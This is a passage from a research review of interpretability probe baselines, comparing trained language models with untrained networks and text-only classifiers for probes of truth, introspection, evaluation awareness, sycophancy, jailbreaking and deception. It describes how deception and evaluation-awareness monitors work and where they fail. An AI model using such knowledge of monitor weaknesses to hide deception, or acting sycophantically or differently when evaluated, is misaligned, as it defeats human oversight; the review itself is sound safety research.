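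Nalagatla and colleagues also corrected one of their first impressions by comparing trained models with random networks. When they plotted every dimension's value across the layers of a trained model, they saw a diamond-shaped lattice that looked the same for every prompt. The lattice also appeared in random networks for language, images and sound, so training could not have created it. Only its finer structure, such as uneven density, was specific to trained models.

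The control uses only one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary between random networks. It also can't show that individual dimensions are special, because random weights remove the learned concepts altogether. *The Dead Salmons* lists a more suitable null model for that purpose, multiplying the trained model's activations by a random rotation matrix. Rotation mixes the dimensions but preserves all the information, as well as every length and angle. If single dimensions detected concepts equally well after rotation, the original ones would not be special. Rotation would be useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe with a penalty on the length of $w$, because rotating $w$ along with the activations gives exactly the same score.

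## Truth, deception and introspection tested on untrained models

Few researchers have run truth probes on untrained models. Those who did found scores near or below chance, which fits the argument that word counts are rarely enough to tell whether a statement is true. A study of introspection, however, found a signal in random networks that readers could easily have attributed to training. No one seems to have made this comparison for deception probes.

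### Truth probes on a randomized Llama

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They asked whether a truth direction exists in the trained model or whether the probe constructs one from any activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, ran true and false statements about animal classes through it, and collected the last token's activation at layer 12. They then trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements and tested them on the other 30%.

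| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine (a linear probe that maximizes the margin between classes) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mass-mean | 0.58 | 1.0 |

Bao and colleagues concluded that the truth direction comes from pretraining. The evidence is strong for this dataset, because the statements, the probes and the number of dimensions were the same in both conditions, and the gap between the conditions is about as large as possible.

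But the test covers only one dataset and one layer. It uses layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there in the trained model, relative to the spread within each class. There is no reason to expect a random network to do best at the same layer.

The 0.58 is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the test set. With 50 test statements, half of them true, a useless probe's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 0.58 could easily be chance. With 500, the standard deviation would be about 0.03, and 0.58 would be evidence that some words were more common in the true statements.

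The result also doesn't show where in the model the truth signal comes from. "Salmon" and "fish" often occur together, so their trained vectors are probably similar before any layer acts on them. That similarity might reveal much of the label for statements that pair an animal with a class. Testing a network with trained embeddings and random layers would show how much the trained layers add.

Training doesn't guarantee a consistent truth direction either. In another experiment, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, the model from the random-weight test, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe can therefore beat its untrained baseline by the widest possible margin on affirmative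 statements and still fail on negated ones.

### Marks's reset LLaMA

An earlier test came out of a disagreement about whether language models make arbitrary combinations of features available to a linear probe. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024), who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, took statements about city locations and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The probes used LLaMA-2-13B's activations at layer 14, on the final period.

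They could detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether exactly one of these held, a combination with no obvious use to the model.

To test whether any large nonlinear network produces such combinations by accident, Marks "reset" the model by shuffling the values of every weight matrix along its last dimension. Probes on the reset model still detected "Alice" and "not", because each token keeps the same vector wherever it occurs. They no longer detected the combination. Their accuracy on it did not exceed 75%, which a probe can reach by predicting yes whenever either word is present. They also couldn't detect truth.

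This kind of shuffle destroys the similarities between tokens in the embedding table only if it reorders the coordinates of each token's vector independently. Using the same reordering for every vector preserves the similarities, because it doesn't change the angle between any two vectors.

The "Alice" result is the closest thing to a test of instruction pairs on an untrained model, because in both cases the label depends on one word near the start of the text and the probe reads a later token. It suggests that a probe on a random network could also distinguish "Pretend you are an honest person" from the deceptive version, at least when the text is as short as Marks's statements.

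The result for combinations shows a limit of the baseline. The trained model clearly beat the reset one on "exactly one of 'Alice' and 'not'", although Marks had picked those features because the combination had no natural meaning. Training seems to make many combinations of words easy to decode, whether or not the model needs them. If the labels in a deception dataset happen to match such a combination, a probe could score well on the trained model and at chance on the untrained one even if neither network represents deception.

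### Scores below chance

Some probes on the reset model scored below 50%, which surprised readers of the post. A probe that learns nothing should get about half the answers right.

The two datasets had 1,500 statements each, and Marks trained the probes on 80% of each and tested them on the rest. The 2,400 training examples had 5,120 dimensions, few enough examples for a linear probe to fit any labels perfectly. Marks suggested that the probes had picked up accidental associations that reversed in the test set, as with the held-out statement about Tokyo. For example, if half the statements about India are true and the training set gets more than its share of the true ones, the India statements left for testing are mostly false.

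Marks acknowledged that the training and test sets were not independent and said that researchers often split small datasets this way. One reader proposed drawing both sets with replacement, which removes the dependence but lets some statements appear in both.

Marks then ran the probes on 10,000 new inputs, mainly to check that scores far below 50% don't persist with more data. Each input was a generated passage followed by a likely or unlikely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". The probes had to identify each of these three choices. None of the labels concerned the truth of a statement, so this larger run doesn't strengthen the result about truth.

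The reset model did badly at distinguishing "true" from "false", even though that word came just before the token where the probe read the activations. This should have been easy with nearly equal attention across tokens, as in the idealized calculation for random networks. Shuffled trained weights may behave differently from freshly drawn ones because they keep any large values that training produced, and large values can make a random attention head concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens. A low untrained score can therefore mean that one kind of random network fails to carry the relevant word forward to the probed token, so testing more than one kind is worthwhile.

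### Following a probe through training

Some developers publish checkpoints from many stages of training, and researchers can train a new probe on each one to see when a label becomes decodable. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, probed 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model for five properties, including truthfulness, toxicity and privacy. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

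An early rise shows that training matters, but how much depends on the score before training, which should differ among the five properties. To test robustness, for example, Qian and colleagues randomly changed the case of 5% of the letters in a sentence, and the probe had to recognize the altered version. Odd capitalization changes how the tokenizer splits words, so a random network might do well on this task. It should do much worse on TruthfulQA, which they used to test truthfulness, where many false answers are common misconceptions.

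Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, included the untrained model in their tests of Pythia-6.9B. They used sequences of four factual statements in which the first three were either all true or all false, and a probe had to predict which. They also measured how often the model completed the final statement correctly.

| Training step | Final statement completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
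|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The untrained score of 0.383 may have the same cause as Marks's results below 50%. Between steps 0 and 1,000, the AUROC rose by 0.084 while the model had learned almost no facts, so this part of the rise probably has little to do with truth. By the end of training, the AUROC was 0.33 above chance, and measuring from the untrained score would inflate this gain to 0.45.

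The label here is whether the *context* is true. A model could track this by detecting that the text is unreliable, so the probe may not show whether the model represents any single statement as false. Ravfogel and colleagues call the analysis of Pythia preliminary.

### How training could create a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues also suggest why a model trained only to predict the next word would learn to separate true from false statements. They propose that false statements cluster in ordinary text, so after one false claim, a model can predict the next claim better by giving more probability to another falsehood.

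They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events had a negative label. Two events from the same article both had negative labels about twice as often as they would if the labels were independent. This evidence is indirect, because reporting that something didn't happen is not making a false claim.

To study the mechanism, they trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, each a subject followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France" and "Paris". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the second attribute better. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving is

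$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is one full bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In their simplest model, attention combines what the model has memorized about the subject $x$ with what it has memorized about the attribute $y$. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute for $x$, and let $e$ and $u$ be sets of perpendicular unit vectors that stand for tokens as inputs and as predictions. The combined vector is

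$$\zeta(x,y) = (\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \alpha_1 e_x) + (\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y)$$

The subject contributes a prediction of its attribute, and the attribute contributes a guess at its subject. Each also subtracts its own vector. If the fact is correct, $g^{-1}(y)$ is $x$ and $g(x)$ is $y$, so the terms cancel in pairs. If it is false, nothing cancels. The squared length is smaller for a true fact by

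$$2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

With all four coefficients equal to 1, the squared length is 0 for a true fact and 4 for a false one.

A linear probe can't measure a vector's length, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true from false at this stage because, as in the Paris and Tokyo example, every subject and attribute appears in both kinds of statement. The model then normalizes the vector, which makes its length detectable in the same way as for repeated words. Components that all the texts share, such as the vector for a position, come out larger when the fact is true.

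An untrained network has the same normalization step, but its weights don't link subjects to their attributes, so a true statement produces no more cancellation than a false one. This is a reason to expect a truth probe to fail before training.

The simulations also show that memorizing facts isn't enough to make truth linearly decodable. In one setting, the model had memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became decodable only after about 7,500. When every training sequence was true and the model learned all its weights, including attention, the truth direction never appeared.

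In Pythia, the two stages overlapped, with probe scores rising while the model was still memorizing facts. The signal built up gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in this model. Their mechanism is therefore one way a truth direction could form, but large models may form theirs differently.

### An untrained score below the text-only floor

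In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, random networks matched a trained model on sentiment because single words reveal it. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), an untrained model did much worse than a word-based classifier on moral wording, which should be just as easy to detect from single words. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 240 sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy across the layers of OLMo-2 1B was 0.586 before the model was trained, 0.942 after 4,000 training steps and 0.953 after 36,000. A classifier that saw only the words, weighted by how rare they were, reached 0.86.

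Someone who compared only the trained and untrained models would attribute a gain of 0.37 to training, but the gain over the word-based classifier is 0.09. The untrained network's activations should preserve the words, so the probe probably failed to extract them. The probe trained for a fixed 50 passes over a small dataset, which may be too few if an untrained network's activations are small. The average over all layers also includes any in which random mixing has obscured the words.

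The timing suggests that the early gains came mostly from vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson ran the same kind of probe on four tasks and recorded when average accuracy first reached 0.70. The easier a task was for the word-based classifier, the earlier this happened. It took 1,000 steps for moral words, 2,000 for sentiment, 5,000 for moral judgments that depend on context, and 6,000 for grammar. A deception probe might likewise outperform its untrained baseline early in training because the model has learned which words resemble "lie".

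### Introspection in random networks

Truth probes mostly fail on random networks, but a probe for introspection succeeded. Researchers test introspection by altering a model's activations and asking whether it can detect or locate the change. A correct answer seems to show that the model can access its own internal state. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the information needed to answer is already easy to decode.

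Their test uses nine numbered sentences. The researchers pick one sentence and add the same vector to the activations of all its words, without changing the text. The model must identify the altered sentence. On the same trials, a linear probe predicts the answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Chance accuracy is one in nine, or 11.1%.

In OLMo 3 32B, with an added vector four times as long as a typical activation, the probe scored 37.2% before the model had any training, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of base training, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

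Rubin and colleagues then removed the instructions and the question, and used three new networks with random weights. They added a random vector to one sentence at layer 6 and trained a probe on layer 24, either directly after the list or after another 256 tokens of neutral text.

| Length of added vector, relative to a typical activation | Probe accuracy directly after the list | Probe accuracy 256 tokens later |
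|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 21.5% |

This experiment uses unaltered input as its control, rather than shuffled labels. Blocking attention from the altered sentence to later tokens completely removed the change from those tokens' activations, so the change must reach them through attention.

It is less clear how a linear probe uses the signal, because the added vector points in a new random direction in every trial. A very large vector may drown out the sentence's own activations once the next layer normalizes them. Later tokens would then receive less of that sentence's usual content, and the probe could learn to recognize what is missing. The sentence numbers might also help the probe. When Rubin and colleagues applied already trained probes to new numbered sentences, accuracy was between 20.6% and 28.9%. Without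 the numbers, it fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%. Removing the numbers also shortens the text, so they don't attribute the drop to numbering alone.

A text-only classifier must score at chance here because the text is the same whichever sentence the researchers alter. The random network scores higher because the intervention adds information to the activations that the text doesn't contain. In the moral-wording study, by contrast, the untrained network scored well below a word-based classifier, so neither baseline can replace the other.

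Rubin and colleagues claim that success on this task doesn't necessarily mean a model has broad access to its own computation, because the architecture alone passes along some of the required signal. They don't conclude that introspection is an illusion. The trained model's probe scores are far above the untrained ones, and naming the right sentence takes more than having the information available.

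They tested only three random networks, all with weights drawn in the same way. They also couldn't determine whether training makes the signal travel further. On unaltered input, the probe on the trained network scored about 14%, slightly above chance, and they couldn't find out why. At a distance of 256 tokens, it scored about the same on altered input, and with the two longest added vectors its scores were below those of the random networks.

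### The missing test for deception

A limited search of preprints found no study that tests a deception probe, rather than a truth probe, on an untrained model. Such a test may exist in an appendix or in unpublished work, but it is not standard practice.

Deception researchers do compare their probes with other probes and with estimated performance ceilings. Natarajan and colleagues use the original instruction-pair probe as a baseline for new ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares several kinds of probe, including one that reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled answer of "No". It also estimates a ceiling on probe performance for each dataset by training a new probe on half the examples and testing it on the other half.

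These comparisons show which probe works best and how far it falls below the ceiling, the best available score, but not whether the ceiling itself depends on training. An untrained model would be most informative as a baseline for the ceiling, because any wording pattern in a dataset occurs in both halves. If a random network also reached 0.95, the ceiling would mostly reflect the dataset.

*Caught in the Act* (2025) uses GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to judge deception from the text alone. This shows whether a capable reader can spot the deception, a much harder standard than a word count. The study also checks whether its probes depend on merely correlated features. In one check, it repeatedly finds a direction that separates the classes, removes it from the activations and trains another probe on what remains. The number of rounds indicates how many directions carry the label, but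 not whether they come from training, because in a random network every word that is more common in deceptive responses supplies its own direction.

If the "Alice" result carries over to deception, an untrained network would score high on the instruction pairs. On insider-trading transcripts and other realistic tests, its score would probably depend on how much honest and deceptive responses differ in wording.

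### Why random directions and shuffled labels are not substitutes

Safety papers often include a control with "random" in its name, which readers could mistake for an untrained baseline. Two common controls of this kind still use the trained model. One replaces the probe's direction with a random direction, and the other trains the probe on random labels.

Suppose a single word reveals the label in every text. A probe on an untrained model's activations would also score well, which would reveal the problem. The other two controls would not reveal it, because both would come out near 0.5, as they would for a genuine deception probe.

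For random directions, part of this follows from symmetry. Reversing a direction $v$ reverses the ranking of the examples, so if $v$ has an AUROC of $A$, then $-v$ has an AUROC of $1-A$. Both directions are equally likely, so the average AUROC over random directions is exactly 0.5 for any model and dataset.

The spread of random-direction AUROCs around 0.5 could be informative, but it is usually small in a high-dimensional space. If activations have 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each, and the two classes differ by 10 standard deviations along one direction, a probe on that direction separates them almost perfectly. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with that direction, so the classes differ by only 0.16 standard deviations along it, which gives an AUROC of about 0.54 or 0.46. The control therefore stays near 0.5 even though the classes are almost perfectly separable,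 and it would do the same if the separation came from one word.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used this control in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which studies whether models represent being under evaluation. They obtained a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that began with phrases like "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They tested it on 100 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the direction's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

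The control supports only the claim that the direction found by Heidari and colleagues separates the two sets of prompts better than random directions do. They take this as confirmation that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. But the two sets come from different sources and may differ in length, format and topic, and a direction that tracked any of these would also beat random directions.

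In their results for Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in later ones. Early layers have done the least processing, so the early signal could come from simple properties of the prompt. That possibility makes a comparison with an untrained network especially worthwhile.

Random directions were more useful in another part of the study, where the researchers checked whether the model mentioned being tested more often on prompts that the probe scored as evaluation-like. They took the highest correlation across layers, which would be above zero even for a meaningless direction. This peak was below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six, it was lower than the peak for random directions, and so no larger than searching through many layers can produce by chance. It was somewhat higher than the random peak in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134)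 and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124).

Heidari and colleagues also applied the probe at different training stages of OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The base model already separated the two kinds of prompt, and fine-tuning strengthened the separation. Their comparison starts after pretraining, but researchers could extend it to an untrained network with the weights the developers released from before the first training step. Rubin and colleagues used those weights at both sizes.

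*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) studies vision-language models that answer questions about an image even when it has been replaced with a black rectangle. A linear probe on the last text token distinguished the black image from the real one with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. As a control, Hong and Quan trained probes on shuffled labels in three of the models, where average accuracy was between 47.8% and 48.6%.

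The random labels show that the probes weren't benefiting from a leak between training and test data. But random labels would give the same result for an untrained network, or for a classifier that read the raw pixels. A black rectangle is easy to tell from a photograph by the pixels alone, and in eight of the nine models, accuracy was at least 99.6% from the first layer on. An untrained network could plausibly do almost as well.

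The ninth model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, started at 19% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Its text tokens receive image information only through separate cross-attention layers, so before the first of these, a question produces the same activation with either image. If one copy of the question is in the training data labeled "real" and the other is in the test data labeled "black", a probe that has memorized the first will get the second wrong. By layer 4, accuracy was 100%.

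Hong and Quan limit their conclusion to the claim that the activations contain a signal that the image is missing. They don't claim that the model uses this signal when it answers. Their conclusion would hold even if a random network did equally well, because it concerns only what the activations contain. To claim that the models had *learned* to detect a missing image, they would need to compare them with untrained models.

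## How much the wording alone predicts

An untrained network shows what a probe can extract from a text through a particular architecture. Training a classifier directly on the words, without a network, is a check that takes less compute. Such classifiers mostly fail to predict factual truth where probes succeed, but they do almost as well as probes on a trained model for several labels closer to AI safety, such as sycophancy and jailbreaking.

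### How a text-only classifier works

A text-only classifier usually starts by counting n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or characters. "Not true" is a word 2-gram and "tru" is a character 3-gram. Word 2-grams capture a little of the word order, and character n-grams let the classifier detect parts of words, such as the "stan" in "Uzbekistan".

Common words like "the" dominate the raw counts but say little about the label. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying the count of each n-gram $w$ by

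$$\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ is the number that contain $w$. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word that occurs in 900 of them gets a weight of about 0.1, and a word that occurs in 10 gets 4.6. A logistic regression then learns one coefficient for each n-gram, just as a linear probe learns one for each dimension of the activations. The largest coefficients identify the words that give the label away.

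This classifier has no knowledge of the world beyond its training examples. Its score on new texts is the text-only floor.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg uses the floor to put probe scores on a common scale. The researcher first declares some restricted information $O$, such as the n-grams of a statement, and the full information $I$, such as the whole statement. For a numerical target $T$, the floor and the ceiling are the largest shares of its variance that any predictor could explain from each:

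$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The headroom is the difference between the two. For labels such as true and false, Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

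With a floor of 0.49, a probe score of 0.97 and a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 0.48/0.51, or 0.94. If the floor were 0.95, the same probe score would give a $U$ of only 0.40. $U$ is negative if the probe scores below the floor.

For published language-model probes, both reference points are approximate. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because predicting a statement's truth takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply. If the real ceiling is lower, $U$ is too low. The floor is the best score that a small set of linear and nonlinear classifiers reached. A better classifier could raise it, in which case $U$ is too high. The n-grams contain nearly all of the information in the text, but the floor measures only how much of it a simple classifier can learn to extract using the probe's training examples.

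Headroom shrinks when the wording gives the label away, which raises the floor, or when even the full input doesn't determine the label, which lowers the ceiling. Garg showed the second case with small transformers that estimate an average effect from a set of noisy studies. To weight the studies correctly, the transformers must infer how much the true effects differ from one study to another. When Garg switched to noisier studies, a probe's $R^2$ for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 82% of the headroom, compared with 78% before, so its lower $R^2$ doesn't show that the model's representation got worse. A deception probe may likewise do worse on a new dataset because the transcripts contain less evidence about the label.

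### Truth probes against the wording

Garg used n-grams of one or two words and of two to four characters to compute floors for the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used in *The Geometry of Truth*. On most datasets, the floor was near the chance level of 0.5. It was 0.46 for the statements about cities, 0.45 for their negations and 0.53 for statements about companies. It was higher for a collection of common claims (0.62) and for Spanish–English translations (0.65, 95% interval 0.52 to 0.76).

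The low baseline score for cities fits the XOR pattern described earlier, in which every city and country appears in both true and false statements. It also agrees with the near-chance scores that Bao and colleagues found for statements about animals in a Llama with random weights.

On the two datasets that compare numbers, however, the floors were 0.99 and 0.97. A sum of word scores is enough to classify these statements, even though they also seem to require knowledge. For example, a classifier could add a number's value when it comes first and subtract it when it follows "than". "Sixty is larger than ninety" would then score 60 − 90 = −30, and the negative score correctly marks it as false. The classifier can learn these values from how often each number appears in each position in true statements. A probe trained and tested on one of these datasets therefore provides little evidence about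 truth.

Transfer between datasets is a better test, because the words that predict the label in one dataset often don't appear in the other. Garg trained the text classifiers on the same source datasets as the published probes and tested them on the same target datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number datasets | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
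| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes recover 92% to 98% of the headroom. This is strong evidence that they don't depend on the wording of their training statements, though they could still depend on other properties that true statements share across topics, such as being more likely text. A floor near chance is unsurprising here because a classifier can't learn Spanish vocabulary from number words.

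In the other two rows, the cues reverse. "Than ninety" suggests a false statement in the "larger than" dataset and a true one in the "smaller than" dataset, so the text classifier gets every answer wrong. The 13B model's probe does almost as badly, which suggests it learned something closer to the order of the numbers than to truth. For cities, the selected text classifier had memorized which city goes with which country in the true statements. Every pair occurs again in the negated dataset with the opposite label, so the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.35. The 70B model's probe scored about the same, though possibly for a different reason. Because these floors are so far below chance, Garg compares the raw scores instead of calculating $U$.

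### When the text accounts for the score

In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to infer the user's age, gender, level of education and socioeconomic status. The probes' accuracy was between 0.94 and 0.98 when the prompt also asked the model about the user. Garg's text-only floors were between 0.92 and 0.98, and every probe score fell within the uncertainty of its floor. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, scored slightly below the floors.

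GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was in the text by design. Classifiers that saw only the user's messages did just as well. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. The classifiers had therefore relied partly on the writing style of the model that generated the text. Datasets of model-written lies could have the same weakness.

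The floors are too high to tell from these data whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user, and they also make $U$ unstable. For education, an accuracy of 0.96 against a floor of 0.97 gives a $U$ of −0.24.

Garg's classifiers predicted coordinates around the world from the spelling of place names alone, with an $R^2$ of 0.61. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2-70B reached 0.91, closing 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score of 1. But for places within New York City, spelling reached 0.33 and the probe on the same model 0.36, so borough names and street numbers could account for the probe's whole score.

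$O$ can be something other than n-grams. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs. Garg's floor predicted the state of a square from which player had placed each disc, ignoring all flips, and was 80% accurate. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" scored 74%. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%. Only the second probe therefore gives evidence that the model tracks flips, and that evidence is strong.

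### Sycophancy, toxicity and jailbreaking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built conversations in which a user makes a claim, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." The model then either gives in or holds its position. GPT-5 labeled the results, and the researchers kept 500 examples of each outcome for each model and subtype, matched for average length. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token and, as a control, a TF-IDF classifier on the responses.

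Lee and Kondor (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, using probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and TF-IDF features of one and two words. The table combines the AUROCs from both studies.

| Label | Model | TF-IDF | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy about facts | Gemma-3-12B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Sycophancy about opinions | Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy about facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.91 |
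| Sycophancy about opinions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Toxicity | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the probes lead by only 0.01 to 0.08. Each test set had about 100 examples, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, even though the probe scores are averages over five random splits. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma's probe may rely partly on surface features, and the wording in their examples does differ. Gemma writes things like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" when it gives in and "Okay, I understand you disagree" when it doesn't.

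These stock phrases may also affect the study's main finding. Probes transferred well between the two subtypes of sycophancy in Gemma (0.87 and 0.91) but poorly in Llama (0.70 and 0.61). Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the subtypes similarly and Llama represents them more separately. But in their examples, Gemma uses nearly the same phrases for both subtypes, so a text classifier might transfer well too. They report TF-IDF scores only within each subtype. Their steering experiments also support the conclusion, but a transfer floor like Garg's would show how much of the difference in probe transfer comes from wording.

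The text classifier slightly beat the probe on jailbreaking prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. When Lee and Kondor removed every test example that contained any of the 50 most predictive words, no jailbreaking examples remained.

For toxicity, removing the predictive words lowered the TF-IDF classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.75. On a test set that matched the vocabulary of toxic and harmless texts, it scored 0.71. Lee and Kondor compared this classifier with probes from the 7B model that they had adapted to a 3B model without new labels. The probes scored 0.95 on the standard test, 0.97 without the predictive words and 0.85 on the matched set. The activations therefore contain information about toxicity that the TF-IDF classifier misses, although the probes' advantage is small on the standard test.

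The baseline score also depends on the amount of training data. On toxicity, TF-IDF scored 0.67 with 25 labeled examples, 0.84 with 500, and 0.90 with the full set of roughly 5,000. A researcher who trains the text classifier on less data than the probe will therefore set the baseline too low.

### Tests that avoid obvious words

Some researchers build their data so that single words don't reveal the label. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o's first texts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers changed how they generated the texts and used a word-count classifier to filter out those dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial".

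The best probe tested on Llama-3.3-70B was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token instead of using only the last one. It averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool use. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same data did far worse.

This result is stronger than a comparison on held-out examples from the same source, because the probe had to work on unfamiliar kinds of text. But it is partly a product of the design, because the filter removed some of the words a text classifier would have learned from, and TF-IDF can't use words it has never seen. Large language models that read the conversation and judged the stakes did slightly better than the probe. The text therefore contains the answer, and the probe's advantage over word counts comes from the model's ability to understand the text.

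*Structured but Silent* (2026) tests a different label, which capabilities a user's request requires, on 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified 79% correctly, compared with about 62% for both an n-gram classifier and a classifier using sentence embeddings from a separate trained model. The embeddings make this a harder comparison than TF-IDF alone because they also capture similarities in meaning.

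### The embedding layer as a baseline

Another baseline uses the language model's own token vectors before any layer has processed them. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) included it in *From Encoding to Generation*, a study of how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct represents emotions. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each of 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions.

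| Method | Accuracy on held-out descriptions |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF classifier | 54.6% |
| Best probe (layer 11) | 63.6% |

The best probe scores 53 points higher than the shuffled-label baseline but only 9 points higher than either of the other baselines. The wording accounts for about 83% of the probe's accuracy above chance, which the shuffled-label control does not show. With 800 test descriptions, a 9-point gap is unlikely to be an accident, so the layers do seem to add something beyond the wording.

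How much the probes improve on TF-IDF depends on which emotions are compared. With a separate probe for each pair of emotions, accuracy on "furious" against "grateful" was 98.0%, compared with 87.5% for TF-IDF. On "afraid" against "terrified", TF-IDF was slightly more accurate than the probe, at 61.4% compared with 60.3%.

Training has shaped the embedding layer's vectors, so the layer is not an untrained baseline. An average of these vectors is a word count that also reflects which words are similar. In this experiment, adding that similarity information did not improve on TF-IDF.

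### What the floor might be for deception

A limited search of preprints found no n-gram or TF-IDF scores for the standard datasets of model deception, though some may exist in appendices. The way researchers build these datasets gives some idea of what such scores would be.

On the instruction pairs used to train the Goldowsky-Dill probe, a text classifier's AUROC depends on whether it reads the prompt. The response is the same after both prompts, so a classifier that reads only the response must have an AUROC of 0.5, while one that also reads the prompt can reach 1. The probe reads activations from the response, but these also contain information about the prompt, so the fair floor is the AUROC of a classifier that reads both.

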